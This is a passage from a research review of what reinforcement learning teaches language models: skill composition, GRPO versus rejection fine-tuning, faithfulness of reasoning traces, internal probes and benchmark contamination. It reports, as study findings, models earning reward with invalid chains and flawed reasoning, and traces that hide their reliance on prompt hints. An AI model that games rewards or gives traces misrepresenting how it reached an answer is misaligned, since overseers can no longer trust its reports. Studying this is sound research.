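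1. **Pretraining.** A small network with random weights learns to predict chains of 5 to 50 moves. Each line gives a word, one legal move and the resulting word. A program picks the moves at random, so the chains have no goal.
2. **The problem.** A program starts from a target letter and expands it several times. The model sees the resulting word and the target, and has to write a chain that leads back to the target.
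3. **The reward.** A chain earns 1 if it has the right layout, each line starts from the word that ended the line before, and the last word is the target. The reward does not depend on whether the moves are legal.
4. **Difficulty.** An attempt can use at most 256 tokens. In the easiest group of problems, a chain of single contractions fits. In the other groups it is too long by one or more lines.

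Suppose the word is bbimrgdg, the target is b, and the budget is only three moves. Single contractions need four:

bbimrgdg → bbqgdg → bbqjg → sqjg → b

The first move contracts imr to q, the second gd to j, the third bb to s, and the last sqjg to b. The model can save a line by making the first two contractions at once, bbimrgdg → bbqjg. It can also merge the last two into bbqjg → b, although the last contraction uses the s produced by the third. Both combined steps are valid because making the contractions one at a time gives the same word, but the pretraining chains contain no such steps.

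An invalid chain can also receive the reward. In bbimrgdg → sqg → b, the j disappears and no rule turns sqg into b, but the chain ends in the right letter. The team therefore checked every move in the finished traces separately from the reward.

### From no successes to success within 16 attempts

The pretrained model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row on a problem probably solves it less than 0.3% of the time. After GRPO, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning combined parts into complete procedures that the pretrained model did not have in any practical sense.

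GRPO provides no learning signal on a problem when every attempt fails, so the model had to learn from easier problems before it could solve the hard ones. In the traces, the model first improved at single contractions, then began to combine them, and finally settled on a stable set of combined steps that it used repeatedly.

The zero is partly a result of the design, though, because single contractions cannot solve the hard problems within 256 tokens. With a larger budget, the pretrained model might have solved some of them slowly. Yang's breakdown of scores would probably count much of this gain as finishing, because reach covers only problems on which the starting model finishes every attempt. Checking each move showed that the model had acquired a new kind of step, which the scores alone would not have revealed.

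The team also varied the pretraining, using a weight ρ that makes contractions more likely whenever one is possible. If a word allows three expansions and one contraction, all otherwise equally likely, the contraction has a probability of 1/4 at ρ = 1 and 4/7 at ρ = 4, the main setting. At low ρ, reinforcement learning never reliably produced combined steps. Raising ρ increases both the number of contractions and how often they occur in a row, so the team built a control with as many contractions as at ρ = 2 but fewer consecutive ones. The results were much like those at ρ = 1, so the model evidently needed examples of consecutive contractions before it could learn to merge them.

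### Why rejection fine-tuning kept the invalid shortcuts

Most comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning also change who wrote the training text, since a teacher model supplies the SFT examples. Rejection fine-tuning avoids this because the model writes its own attempts. The checker discards those with wrong answers, and SFT continues on the rest. In the grammar experiment, rejection fine-tuning and GRPO used the same problems, four attempts per problem and the same optimiser. Rejection fine-tuning improved quickly at first and then levelled off, and its traces contained many invalid shortcuts. Under GRPO, the model's combined steps became increasingly valid.

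The difference comes from the failed attempts. Take a group of G attempts, of which n succeed. Suppose some type of step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. If we add up the GRPO advantages of all the attempts that contain the step, we get

$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}\right)$$

The sum is positive if the step is more common among successes than among failures, and negative if it is less common. Suppose two of four attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and both failures. The sum is 2 × (1/2 − 1) = −1, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model to reproduce both successes in full, including the one that contains the shortcut.

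The paper's appendix sets out some of the limits of this argument. With unlimited samples and very small updates, GRPO and rejection fine-tuning push the model in the same direction, which is why rejection fine-tuning does well early on. They differ only over many rounds of training on small samples. GRPO would also reinforce an invalid shortcut if it reached the target every time, so the result depends on such shortcuts often failing.

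### Boolean circuits in a pretrained model

A 12-layer network trained on meaningless letters could simply memorise a list of useful rewrites. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on Boolean circuits, which combine true-or-false inputs through gates such as AND, OR and XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). The model has to simplify a circuit step by step within 128 tokens.

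In this version, the cold start is SFT that taught the model what each gate does, under invented names, and how to remove one gate at a time. SFT showed it none of the combined steps that the team later examined. GRPO then rewarded correct final answers.

After SFT, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit the budget, but it rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, with 16 attempts at each circuit, it solved 27 of 40 that required saving one line, 20 that required saving two, 6 that required saving three and 4 that required saving four. Every step in these solutions was valid.

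Variable names changed from circuit to circuit, so the team could test whether the model had learned an operation or a specific string of text. X and Y below stand for any expression.

| Combined step | Needed during GRPO | Correct uses on new circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

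The third step extends the new skill to a pattern that training never required. It closely resembles the first two, because in all three the bracket has a constant value and drops out. The fourth is a standard law of Boolean algebra that was almost certainly in Qwen's pretraining data, yet the model never used it. This makes it less likely that GRPO simply brought back textbook knowledge. It also shows that the new skill extended only to a similar pattern.

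### Learning to apply one function after another

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. For example, one removes repeated letters and another reverses the string. Applied in that order, they turn "balloon" into "balon" and then "nolab".

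Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned all 25 functions separately, by rejection fine-tuning. The team showed it the functions' definitions while it generated the training traces but removed the definitions from the fine-tuning prompts, so the model had to memorise what each name meant. In the second stage, it trained on combinations of some of the functions, and the team then tested it on combinations of the others.

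Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but the model still solved fewer than 25% of two-function problems and almost no three-function problems. After reinforcement learning on two-function problems, it solved 64% of new ones and 27% of three-function problems, which it had never practised. When the model was trained instead with several rounds of rejection fine-tuning on the same two-function problems, it solved 15% of new ones and at most 2.6% of three-function problems.

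The model's mistakes also changed. Before the second stage, most of its wrong answers to three-function problems resulted from ignoring part of the nested expression or misreading its structure. After reinforcement learning on pairs, the model no longer ignored any function, and most of its errors came from applying a single function wrongly.

Yuan and colleagues argue from these results that reinforcement learning does more than make existing solutions more frequent. On problems with five functions, the trained model's lead over its starting model grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yue's team had found the opposite pattern, with the starting model overtaking the trained one as attempts increased. On easy problems, the gap did narrow with more attempts. Yuan and colleagues suggest that standard benchmarks contain too many problems that the base model can already solve,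 which leaves it little to gain from learning a new skill.

The habit of combining steps also carried over to Countdown, a number puzzle. One model had learned the basics of both the string task and Countdown by rejection fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning on combined string functions raised its score on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%, while training on single functions raised it only to about 20%. A model that had learned to combine string functions but not the basics of Countdown failed completely at the puzzles.

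Some of this may have happened because reinforcement learning restored a skill that the cold start had suppressed. Llama's pretraining data surely included a lot of code with nested function calls. The first stage then trained the model on about 116,000 examples that each contained a single function, which may have taught it to stop after one. Testing the original Llama on nested functions, with the definitions in the prompt, would show how much of this skill it had before the cold start. Abdulsalam and colleagues raise a similar objection, which is why they controlled the pretraining.

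Rejection fine-tuning is also a looser control here than in the grammar experiment, because the model made new attempts only between rounds of fine-tuning, whereas reinforcement learning used new attempts for every update.

### Separate skills or whole solutions in the cold start

Hu and colleagues cite Yuan's experiment as evidence that separate skills make a better cold start than whole reasoning traces, but Yuan's team didn't compare the two. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) does compare them.

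Their questions are about invented people. One might ask for the job of a newspaper editor's business partner, and the model may have to read who the editor is in the prompt and recall the partner from training. One cold start used mixed questions like this, while the other used some questions that need only the prompt and some that need only memory. The table shows Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on mixed questions after SFT alone.

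| Cold start | Familiar chains of relations | New chains | Chains with an untrained relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate skills | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
| Mixed questions | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |

Reinforcement learning on mixed questions then nearly doubled the scores of the model that had learned the skills separately, and the model still outscored its earlier version when both were allowed 512 attempts per question. The other model gained almost nothing. Its high starting score can't fully explain this, because very little was also gained by a model that had a smaller cold start on mixed questions and began with a score similar to the separate-skills model's.

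Two other teams found that reinforcement learning did not teach models to combine skills that the cold start had taught only separately. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct arithmetic with scrambled digits, then used reinforcement learning to train it on problems with three to five linked parts. This helped only if the cold start had included two-part problems. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) had models write programs that transform coloured grids. After a cold start on one-step programs, GRPO produced no correct two-step programs.

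Ma and Anand also found that most two-step examples are useless because a single step gives the same result. For example, flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, which is one operation in their language. With 250 examples that had no such shortcut, SFT alone raised the share of two-step tasks solved within 64 attempts from zero to 33.6%. GRPO added about 2 percentage points at 64 attempts and nothing at 256 or more, and it did not extend the models' ability to three-step programs.

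These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Cheng's "separate" questions each had two to five steps, so that cold start taught the model to link facts, though never a fact from the prompt to one from memory. The tasks also differ in how easily a model can first succeed by chance. Yuan's prompts name the functions and their order, so the model only has to apply them. Ma and Anand's models had to find the right one of about 14,000 ordered pairs, drawn from 119 operations. Krishnamurthy's reinforcement learning started on problems with three linked parts, skipping those with two, so it may have had too few early successes to reinforce.

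Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) formalize this need for early successes in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*. Reinforcement learning makes a step more common if the model already takes it in some attempts and those attempts succeed more often than the rest. In experiments based on Yuan's string functions, they got the best results when the cold start covered every function in examples that combined them and reinforcement learning used different combinations. This result fits Cheng's failed cold start, which drew its mixed questions from the same pool as the reinforcement learning questions.

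A cold start therefore seems to work best if its examples show steps being linked but leave out many of the links, so that the model learns those through reinforcement learning. Wei and Kim's theorem about dead ends also suggests this, since it requires the model to practise moves that the examples omit.

### Choosing between methods it has seen

In a second experiment, Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that whole solutions were a good cold start, provided they were varied. In some problems the model had to compute the result of several operations on a number, and in others it had to recover the original number from the result. A forward solution works through the operations in order, and a backward solution undoes them starting from the last. Each method suits one kind of problem. The cold start used problems with two to five operations, and both reinforcement learning and the test used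 six to nine.

| Methods in the cold start | Before RL (%) | After RL (%) | After RL, find the result (%) | After RL, find the original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0 | 58.3 | 99.3 | 11.0 |
| Backward only | 24.5 | 50.8 | 11.6 | 96.0 |
| Both, chosen at random | 47.0 | 95.7 | 97.1 | 94.1 |

The model whose cold start included both methods learned within about 40 updates which one to use. A model whose cold start included only one became better at it but never found the other, even though the other took only a few lines of simple arithmetic. This is strong evidence that the cold start can limit what a short run of reinforcement learning finds. Combining known steps, as in the circuits, appears to be much easier than finding a different method.

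### How far small, clean tasks speak for large models

The grammar experiment is a clear counterexample to the claim that reinforcement learning can never build a new procedure, but it provides little evidence about how often this happens in ordinary training. These tasks deliberately exclude any complete solution that the model could have remembered, so it can succeed only through acquisition. A large model's training data contains millions of complete solutions in mathematics and programming, so there is far more to elicit.

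Real problems also rarely divide into clearly separate skills. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills separately. The models often scored over 69% on each skill but mostly failed on problems that needed both. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found the same pattern for operations on lists and trees. On a task whose branches have to merge, their models trained only on single steps were nearly perfect at those steps but solved almost no long problems. Accumulated errors explain only part of this failure, because a model that is right on 99% of single steps would still complete 74% of 30-step problems if its errors were independent. The situations in the middle of a long problem were probably too different from those in training.

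Even on Countdown, a model's performance depends on the shape of the solution, which an average score would hide. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, represented each solution as a tree. What models learned through reinforcement learning carried over to shapes not seen in training, but they learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones, and stayed unreliable on those with the nesting on the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)).

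The evidence from larger models and more natural tasks is encouraging but less precise. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. After reinforcement learning on the original problems, a model with 4 billion parameters solved 40% of chains of three, and one with 30 billion solved 58%. With training on pairs, the figures were 69% and 78%. Both models could already solve many such chains without training on pairs, so the whole gain could come from greater reliability. In a small trial by He and colleagues, training on requests that need several software tools also worked better than training on single calls.

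The negative results have the same limits as the positive ones. Krishnamurthy trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 20 passes over 2,048 examples, then for at most 1,000 updates of reinforcement learning. A larger model with a broader cold start might have found the second method. Ma and Anand tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the more capable ones learned more from the two-step examples, but they too tested a single family of programs.

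## Whether the written steps do any work, and what changes inside the network

In an artificial task, a program can verify every step, but even a valid step may have no effect on the answer. A model could settle on its answer as soon as it reads the question, then write a page of correct algebra that leads to it. To test for this, researchers edit a trace while the model is answering and see whether the answer changes, or they measure activity inside the network at different points in training. Unlike the experiments with damaged training examples, editing a trace this way doesn't change the model's weights.

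### Editing a trace while the model answers

Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 6. In its trace it works out 10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 = 42, then adds them to get 102.

| Edit to the trace | If the model still answers 102 | If the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after "10 × 6 = 60" and demand an answer | It did not need the remaining steps | It needed them, or the sudden stop confused it |
| Change 42 to 36 | It corrected the error, or ignored the text | An answer of 96 follows the written steps |
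| Swap in a trace for 23 × 4 | It did not need this trace's content | An answer of 92 copies whatever the trace concludes |

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) separates whether a model needs its trace from whether a wrong trace constrains what the model writes next. Stopping the trace early tests the first, and planting an error in it tests the second. A model can need its trace and still recover from an error in it.

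A trace can also be useful without faithfully describing the computation. The same paper cites an experiment in which RL-trained reasoning models relied on hints in the prompt, but their traces mentioned doing so less than 20% of the time. A trace that omits the hint may still help the model, but a reader would not learn from it where the answer came from. The mazes with swapped search logs are a more extreme case, since better answers came with extra text that did not describe any search for those answers.

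### Cutting traces short with and without a cold start

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turned early stopping into a score. (The test itself comes from Lanham and colleagues in 2023, according to *LIFT* (2025), which measures the drop in the answer's log-probability.) Let p_k be the probability that the model gives its final answer when the trace stops after k tokens, and p_T the probability with all T tokens. The causal importance of the trace is

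$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. If the probability jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 halfway through the trace, the score is about 0.18 with natural logarithms. If it never changes, the score is zero. A low score does not always mean that the trace was unnecessary, however. If the jump comes after the first tenth of the trace, the score is only 0.04, even though the model needed that tenth.

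The team also measured sufficiency, which is whether someone else could get the answer from the trace. They deleted the answer from the trace and asked GPT-4o-mini to solve the problem from the trace alone, then from the trace and the question. The sufficiency score is the share of cases in which the two answers agree.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 40 kinds of puzzle and mathematics problem, without a cold start. The causal importance of the reasoning trace fell on 19 of the tasks, and its sufficiency fell on 17. To check whether the reasoning mattered, they also trained models to answer immediately. On tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, the models that wrote traces were about 5 points less accurate than the immediate-answer models. On the other tasks, they were 18 points more accurate. So reinforcement learning can raise accuracy while the trace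 contributes nothing, but this depends heavily on the task.

The team then chose eight tasks with scores near zero and added a cold start on traces from OpenAI's o3-mini. They trained only on the reasoning text, without the separate final answer. The scores below were taken at the end of the reinforcement learning that followed.

| Traces in the cold start | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
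| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at around 30% without a cold start and reached roughly 50–63% with the larger cold starts. This is good evidence that a cold start can change more than a trace's style, since the model's answers came to depend on the text. It doesn't show that the model acquired a new ability, because a model that could already rotate a matrix step by step, but usually guessed the result, would show the same change once it had learned to write out the steps.

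Rewarding causal importance or sufficiency along with correct answers also raised both scores, without any cold start. Unused traces therefore result from rewarding only the answer, not from reinforcement learning in general. Accuracy stayed about the same as with the ordinary reward, which suggests that the accuracy gain after the cold start came from the methods in o3-mini's traces rather than from the model's greater dependence on its text.

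### Planted errors and altered conclusions

Two other teams compared SFT models with versions further trained with reinforcement learning. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, had OpenAI's o3 write flawed arguments for 7,186 questions, then put each argument at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, gave models traces with altered conclusions and counted how often the final answer matched the new conclusion. Most of their traces came from other models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, so their study is the closest published comparison to a trace swap.

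| Models and test | Base (%) | SFT (%) | RL only (%) | SFT, then RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, planted argument | 59.3 | 60.1 | 58.7 | 46.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B, planted argument | 65.9 | 61.4 | | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B family, altered conclusion, graduate science | | 40.8 | | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B family, altered conclusion, general facts | | 81.8 | | 49.6 |

In the last two rows, the SFT model is DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model, and the other is Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview, which is the same model after further training with reinforcement learning. In every row, adding reinforcement learning to SFT weakened the link between the trace and the answer.

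Part of this drop may be good behaviour, because a model that gets better at recovering from errors can score worse on *RFEval*. The test counts an output as faithful if the reasoning and answer agree, the model explains any change of position, and the planted argument changes either the reasoning's conclusion or the answer. Suppose the planted argument gives 96 for 17 × 6. A model that answers 96 passes. A model that accepts 96 in its reasoning and then answers 102 without comment fails, as it should. But a model that points out the slip and returns to 102 also fails, because its conclusion is the same as it was without the planted argument. Han and colleagues report that most failures across the 12 models they tested were unexplained inconsistencies like the 96-to-102 switch, so the problem is real, but the table doesn't separate these from failures where the model corrected the planted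 error.

The results for altered conclusions are similarly ambiguous, because some of those conclusions contradicted everything before them and a careful reader would ignore them too. But the Skywork model also followed fewer of the conclusions that came with a plausible justification than the other model did (28% against 43% on the science questions). When Xiong and colleagues inserted a misleading step earlier in the trace, the two models were about equally faithful, at 58% and 56% on science and 68% for both on general facts. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the final answer less dependent on the stated conclusion without much changing how the model uses intermediate steps.

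### Models that do not need the trace

Other comparisons give conflicting results on which training makes a model depend on its trace. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) asked models for an answer before and after reasoning. Distilled models changed their answer in 65% of cases, compared with 24% for full reasoning models and 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned ones. By contrast, *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that 74–88% of the steps from OpenAI's o4-mini were necessary on five of six tasks, and attributes this to reinforcement learning. But the paper's grouping of models can't support that explanation, because it classes Grok-4 among models without such training, while xAI announced Grok 4 as the product of very large-scale reinforcement learning.

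Whether a model relies on its written steps may depend more on its ability than on how it was trained. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tried to predict the final answer to general-knowledge questions from activity inside the DeepSeek-R1 models as they reasoned. In the full model, with 671 billion parameters, the prediction was accurate early in the trace. In the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, it started near chance and improved only in the second half. A large model that can already recall a fact has little need for a trace, while a small one may need the trace to reach the answer. A fair comparison of SFT with reinforcement learning would use questions that both models get wrong when they answer immediately.

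### Grading the reasoning behind right answers

A trace can determine the answer and still be bad reasoning. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) examines hard problems, defined as those that models solved in fewer than 10% of attempts before reinforcement learning. The paper calls a hard problem unlearnable if training included at least one correct attempt but the final success rate was still below 10%. Across three small models, 17–30% of the hard problems were unlearnable in all three training runs.

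The team sampled 100 unlearnable problems, 100 hard problems that the model did learn, and 100 easy ones. They collected attempts with correct final answers and had GPT-5-mini grade the reasoning from 0 to 5. The reasoning was worst on the unlearnable problems, and the gap between these and the learned hard problems grew during training.

One example problem is to find the volume of the region where |x + y + z| + |x + y − z| ≤ 8 and no coordinate is negative. The left side equals twice the larger of x + y and z, so both must be at most 4. The base of the region is a triangle with area 8, the height is 4, and the volume is 32. The model instead described the region as a flat square with area 256 and multiplied by an unexplained 1/8. It also got 32, and the checker gave the response full reward.

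Some of the difference in quality would exist even if unlearnable problems were not special. Suppose a model reaches the right answer through bad reasoning in 1% of attempts at any problem. Half of its correct attempts are then flawed on a problem with a 2% success rate, compared with 2% of them on a problem with a 50% success rate. Both groups of hard problems started with success rates below 10%, which limits this effect, but the unlearnable ones may have started lower within that range.

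The team tried controlling the number of correct attempts in each update, making 64 attempts per problem, and fine-tuning on correct responses from another model, but none of these closed the gap. A cold start on correct traces was therefore not enough for these problems, at least in models with up to 3 billion parameters. The grades also show why pass@k can overstate what a model can do, which is the problem CoT-Pass@K is meant to fix.

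Reinforcing a lucky answer can make a model worse at other problems. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment that trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B repeatedly on a single geometry problem, for which a rewarded attempt was just "40" with no working. After 58 updates, the average response had shrunk from 511 tokens to 46, and accuracy on MATH-500 had dropped from 65% to 48%. By contrast, in a run that *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes, the model still wrote normal solutions to other problems even though its responses to the training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9.

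### Steering a base model

To investigate whether training created a new process inside the network, researchers examine activations, the numbers the network computes at each layer for each token. Editing the text can't show whether such a process exists.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) built a hybrid of a base model and a thinking model to test whether the base model could reason like the thinking model without any change to its weights.

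1. They grouped the sentences in reasoning models' traces by their activations, which gave a set of step types.
2. For each type, they found a steering vector. Adding this vector to the base model's activations makes it write that type of step.
3. The base model then solved problems while the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add, and when.

In the best result among several pairs of models, the hybrid closed 91% of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model on GSM8K and MATH-500, with steering on only 12% of tokens.

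This is stronger evidence for elicitation than matching pass@k curves, because the team intervened directly and the base model wrote the steps itself. It applies to school and competition mathematics, which base models already handle well. Hu and colleagues cite a related finding by Ward and colleagues that base models already contain directions for backtracking.

The hybrid still needs the trained model to supply the timing, and timing may be a large part of the skill. To backtrack at the right moment, a model has to detect that the last step failed. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that post-training adds this ability to choose when to use each step. Testing a base model with the right vectors but a simple timing rule, such as backtracking every 200 tokens, would show how much of the gain depends on timing.

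### Features that appear during training

Researchers also use a sparse autoencoder to look for new structure in the activations. This second network learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary. Researchers call each entry a feature and name it after the text on which it is most active.

The study of sample difficulty (May 2026) tracked features through 29 checkpoints of reinforcement learning. It scored each feature by how much more active the feature was on reasoning-related words than on other words. Thirteen features scored near zero in the early checkpoints, and their scores then rose steadily. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning builds new reasoning behaviours that the base model lacks.

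The examples don't support so strong a claim. The paper describes four of the 13 features. One is active on "The final answer is" followed by a box, another on "we can write", a third on the start of a structured solution, such as "Identify the condition", and the fourth on words such as "using" and "start". The scores could rise in the same way if training only made these stock phrases more common.

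The method is also biased towards finding new features. The researchers trained the dictionary on the final checkpoint, so it may fit earlier checkpoints poorly. They then looked for rising scores among 24,576 features, and some scores will rise by chance. A score near zero means only that a feature was no more active on reasoning words than elsewhere, so the feature could still have been present.

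Using the paper's reasoning features to guide training raised the average over five benchmarks to 38.4%, from 36.7% with ordinary GRPO. But another table in the paper lists ordinary GRPO at 37.6%, and the remaining difference of 0.8 points is about what one more correct AIME problem would add to the average.

Two later studies support a more modest reading. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* used one fixed dictionary throughout training and found that formatting features grew stronger while the set of reasoning features stayed stable. This pattern held across dictionary types, but the individual features mostly did not match between sparse and dense dictionaries, so whether a particular feature counts as new depends partly on the type of dictionary used. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports that in models trained on games, reinforcement learning strengthened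 features tied to the prompt.

### Probes that hardly changed

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from a model's activations. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, used probes to test whether reinforcement learning makes errors easier to detect inside a model. They took OLMo-2-1B's correct solutions to GSM8K problems, planted an arithmetic mistake in an early step, and let the model finish. They then used the probe to distinguish altered solutions from unaltered ones, based on the activations at a later number that depended on that step.

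Bangera and Gupta repeated this at 13 checkpoints and measured AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random damaged solution above a random undamaged one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probes scored between 0.798 and 0.840 for one type of error, with no clear trend, and their scores for the other two types were just as stable. A separate probe distinguished early checkpoints from late ones at the final answer token (0.93) but hardly at all in the reasoning steps. They conclude that reinforcement learning only "sharpens" the model, which is another name for elicitation.

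The behavioural results fit the sharpening explanation less well than the paper suggests. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. The paper treats the second rise as proof that the model already had the knowledge. But if fine-tuning only sharpened the model, pass@256 should stay level or fall, as it did in Yue's experiments. A real rise would mean that the model could solve a few problems it couldn't solve before within 256 attempts.

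The rise is too small to support either reading. The team measured pass@256 on 128 problems, so the change is about three problems, which could be sampling luck. The first checkpoint had also been through 200 updates of reinforcement learning. Its high score shows that the model could solve most of the problems within 256 attempts by then, but doesn't show whether it could before reinforcement learning began.

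The flat probe scores are also weaker evidence than they look. In a follow-up with more data, the probe averaged 0.983 at the sixth layer, which left little room for improvement there. First-try accuracy had risen by only 3.3 points, so little may have changed inside the network. And a model can get better at acting on an error signal without the signal becoming clearer. Comparing how often each checkpoint repaired the planted mistakes would test this directly.

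### What internal measurements leave open about new problems

A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, and a feature shows that some pattern of activity occurs with some kind of text. Neither shows that the model uses the information or pattern. To show that it affects the answer, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens, as Venhoff's team did.

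Even a real internal change may not help on new problems. The study of sample difficulty trained separate models on easy, medium and hard problems and counted the features that emerged in only one of them. Training on hard problems produced 35 such features, compared with 5 for easy problems and 4 for medium. But the model trained on hard problems had the lowest average score on five mathematics benchmarks. It scored 31.9%, while the easy-problem model scored 33.6% and the medium-problem model 38.1%.

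The same caution applies to SFT. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared a base model, an SFT model and an RL model using a shared dictionary of features, and found many more features specific to the SFT model than to the RL model. Hu and colleagues cite a similar result by Park and colleagues, in which SFT brought many new attention heads (the parts of a network that carry information between tokens) into use and GRPO far fewer. The new features and heads could support new abilities, or they could reproduce a teacher's vocabulary and habits. Blocking them while the model works on an unfamiliar subject would help distinguish these possibilities, because blocking those that carry only style should have little effect on accuracy.

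## Errors that create false gains and false failures

Nearly all the evidence so far, including the measurements inside networks, depends on comparing scores before and after training. A leaked test question, an awkward prompt, a software fault or luck can change a score by more than the effect under study. These errors can make a model seem to have learned something it hasn't, or hide what it did learn.

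### Test questions in the pretraining data

Much pretraining text comes from the web, where people post benchmark questions with their solutions. A model trained on those pages can answer the questions from memory, and researchers then call the benchmark contaminated for that model.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for this by giving models only the first 60% of each question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed more than half of the MATH-500 questions word for word and gave the right answer to 53.6% of them. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model completed exactly.

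| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A high rate is strong evidence that the model has seen the test, but a low rate is weaker evidence that the test is clean, because the model may have seen a paraphrase. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern of contamination in the newer Qwen3-8B.

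This affects several results on elicitation. Yang's experiment with ten short solutions and the study of overtraining both used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so some of the ability that training brought out, or that the base model showed over many attempts, may have been recall.

### New problems and altered ones

The simplest control is a test that did not exist when the model was trained. Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps, built from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 700 expressions of one length and tested it on 300 others. The answers are long decimals that a model rarely gets exactly right, so the reward gave partial credit for close answers.

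With correct rewards, the score rose steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains that faded on the longer expressions, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model. Random rewards had worked well on MATH-500, and Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the difference. But long decimal arithmetic also differs from competition mathematics in the skill it needs and in how the team rewarded it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of contamination.

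*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested public models on AIME 2024 and on the newer edition of the same competition, AIME 2025. LIMR, trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning, scored 10 points above its starting model on the 2024 problems (30.7% against 20.7%) but about a point below it on the 2025 problems. OpenThinker, an SFT model, beat its own starting model by about 18 points in both years. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning overfits and SFT generalises better. However, the reinforcement-learning and SFT models had different starting models, and the Qwen-Math models could write only 4,096 tokens while the SFT models could write 32,768.

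Researchers can also alter a known problem. The equation √(x + 6) = x has the solution 3. Changing the 6 to 12 makes the solution 4, so a memorised answer fails but a memorised method still works. Changing the structure to get √(x + 6) = −x is a harder test. Squaring gives the same two candidates as before, 3 and −2, but now −2 is correct. A model that has learned to square both sides and keep the positive root gets it wrong.

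*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B handled changed numbers well, but stopped using its usual method of writing Python code when a question was retold with a different story. The evidence is a handful of examples, but it suggests that the model had memorised methods as well as answers, which a test that changes only the numbers would miss.

### Rewards that carry no information

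Shao and colleagues showed that GRPO can raise a score even when the rewards are useless. They used increasingly poor rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 under their default prompt before this training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
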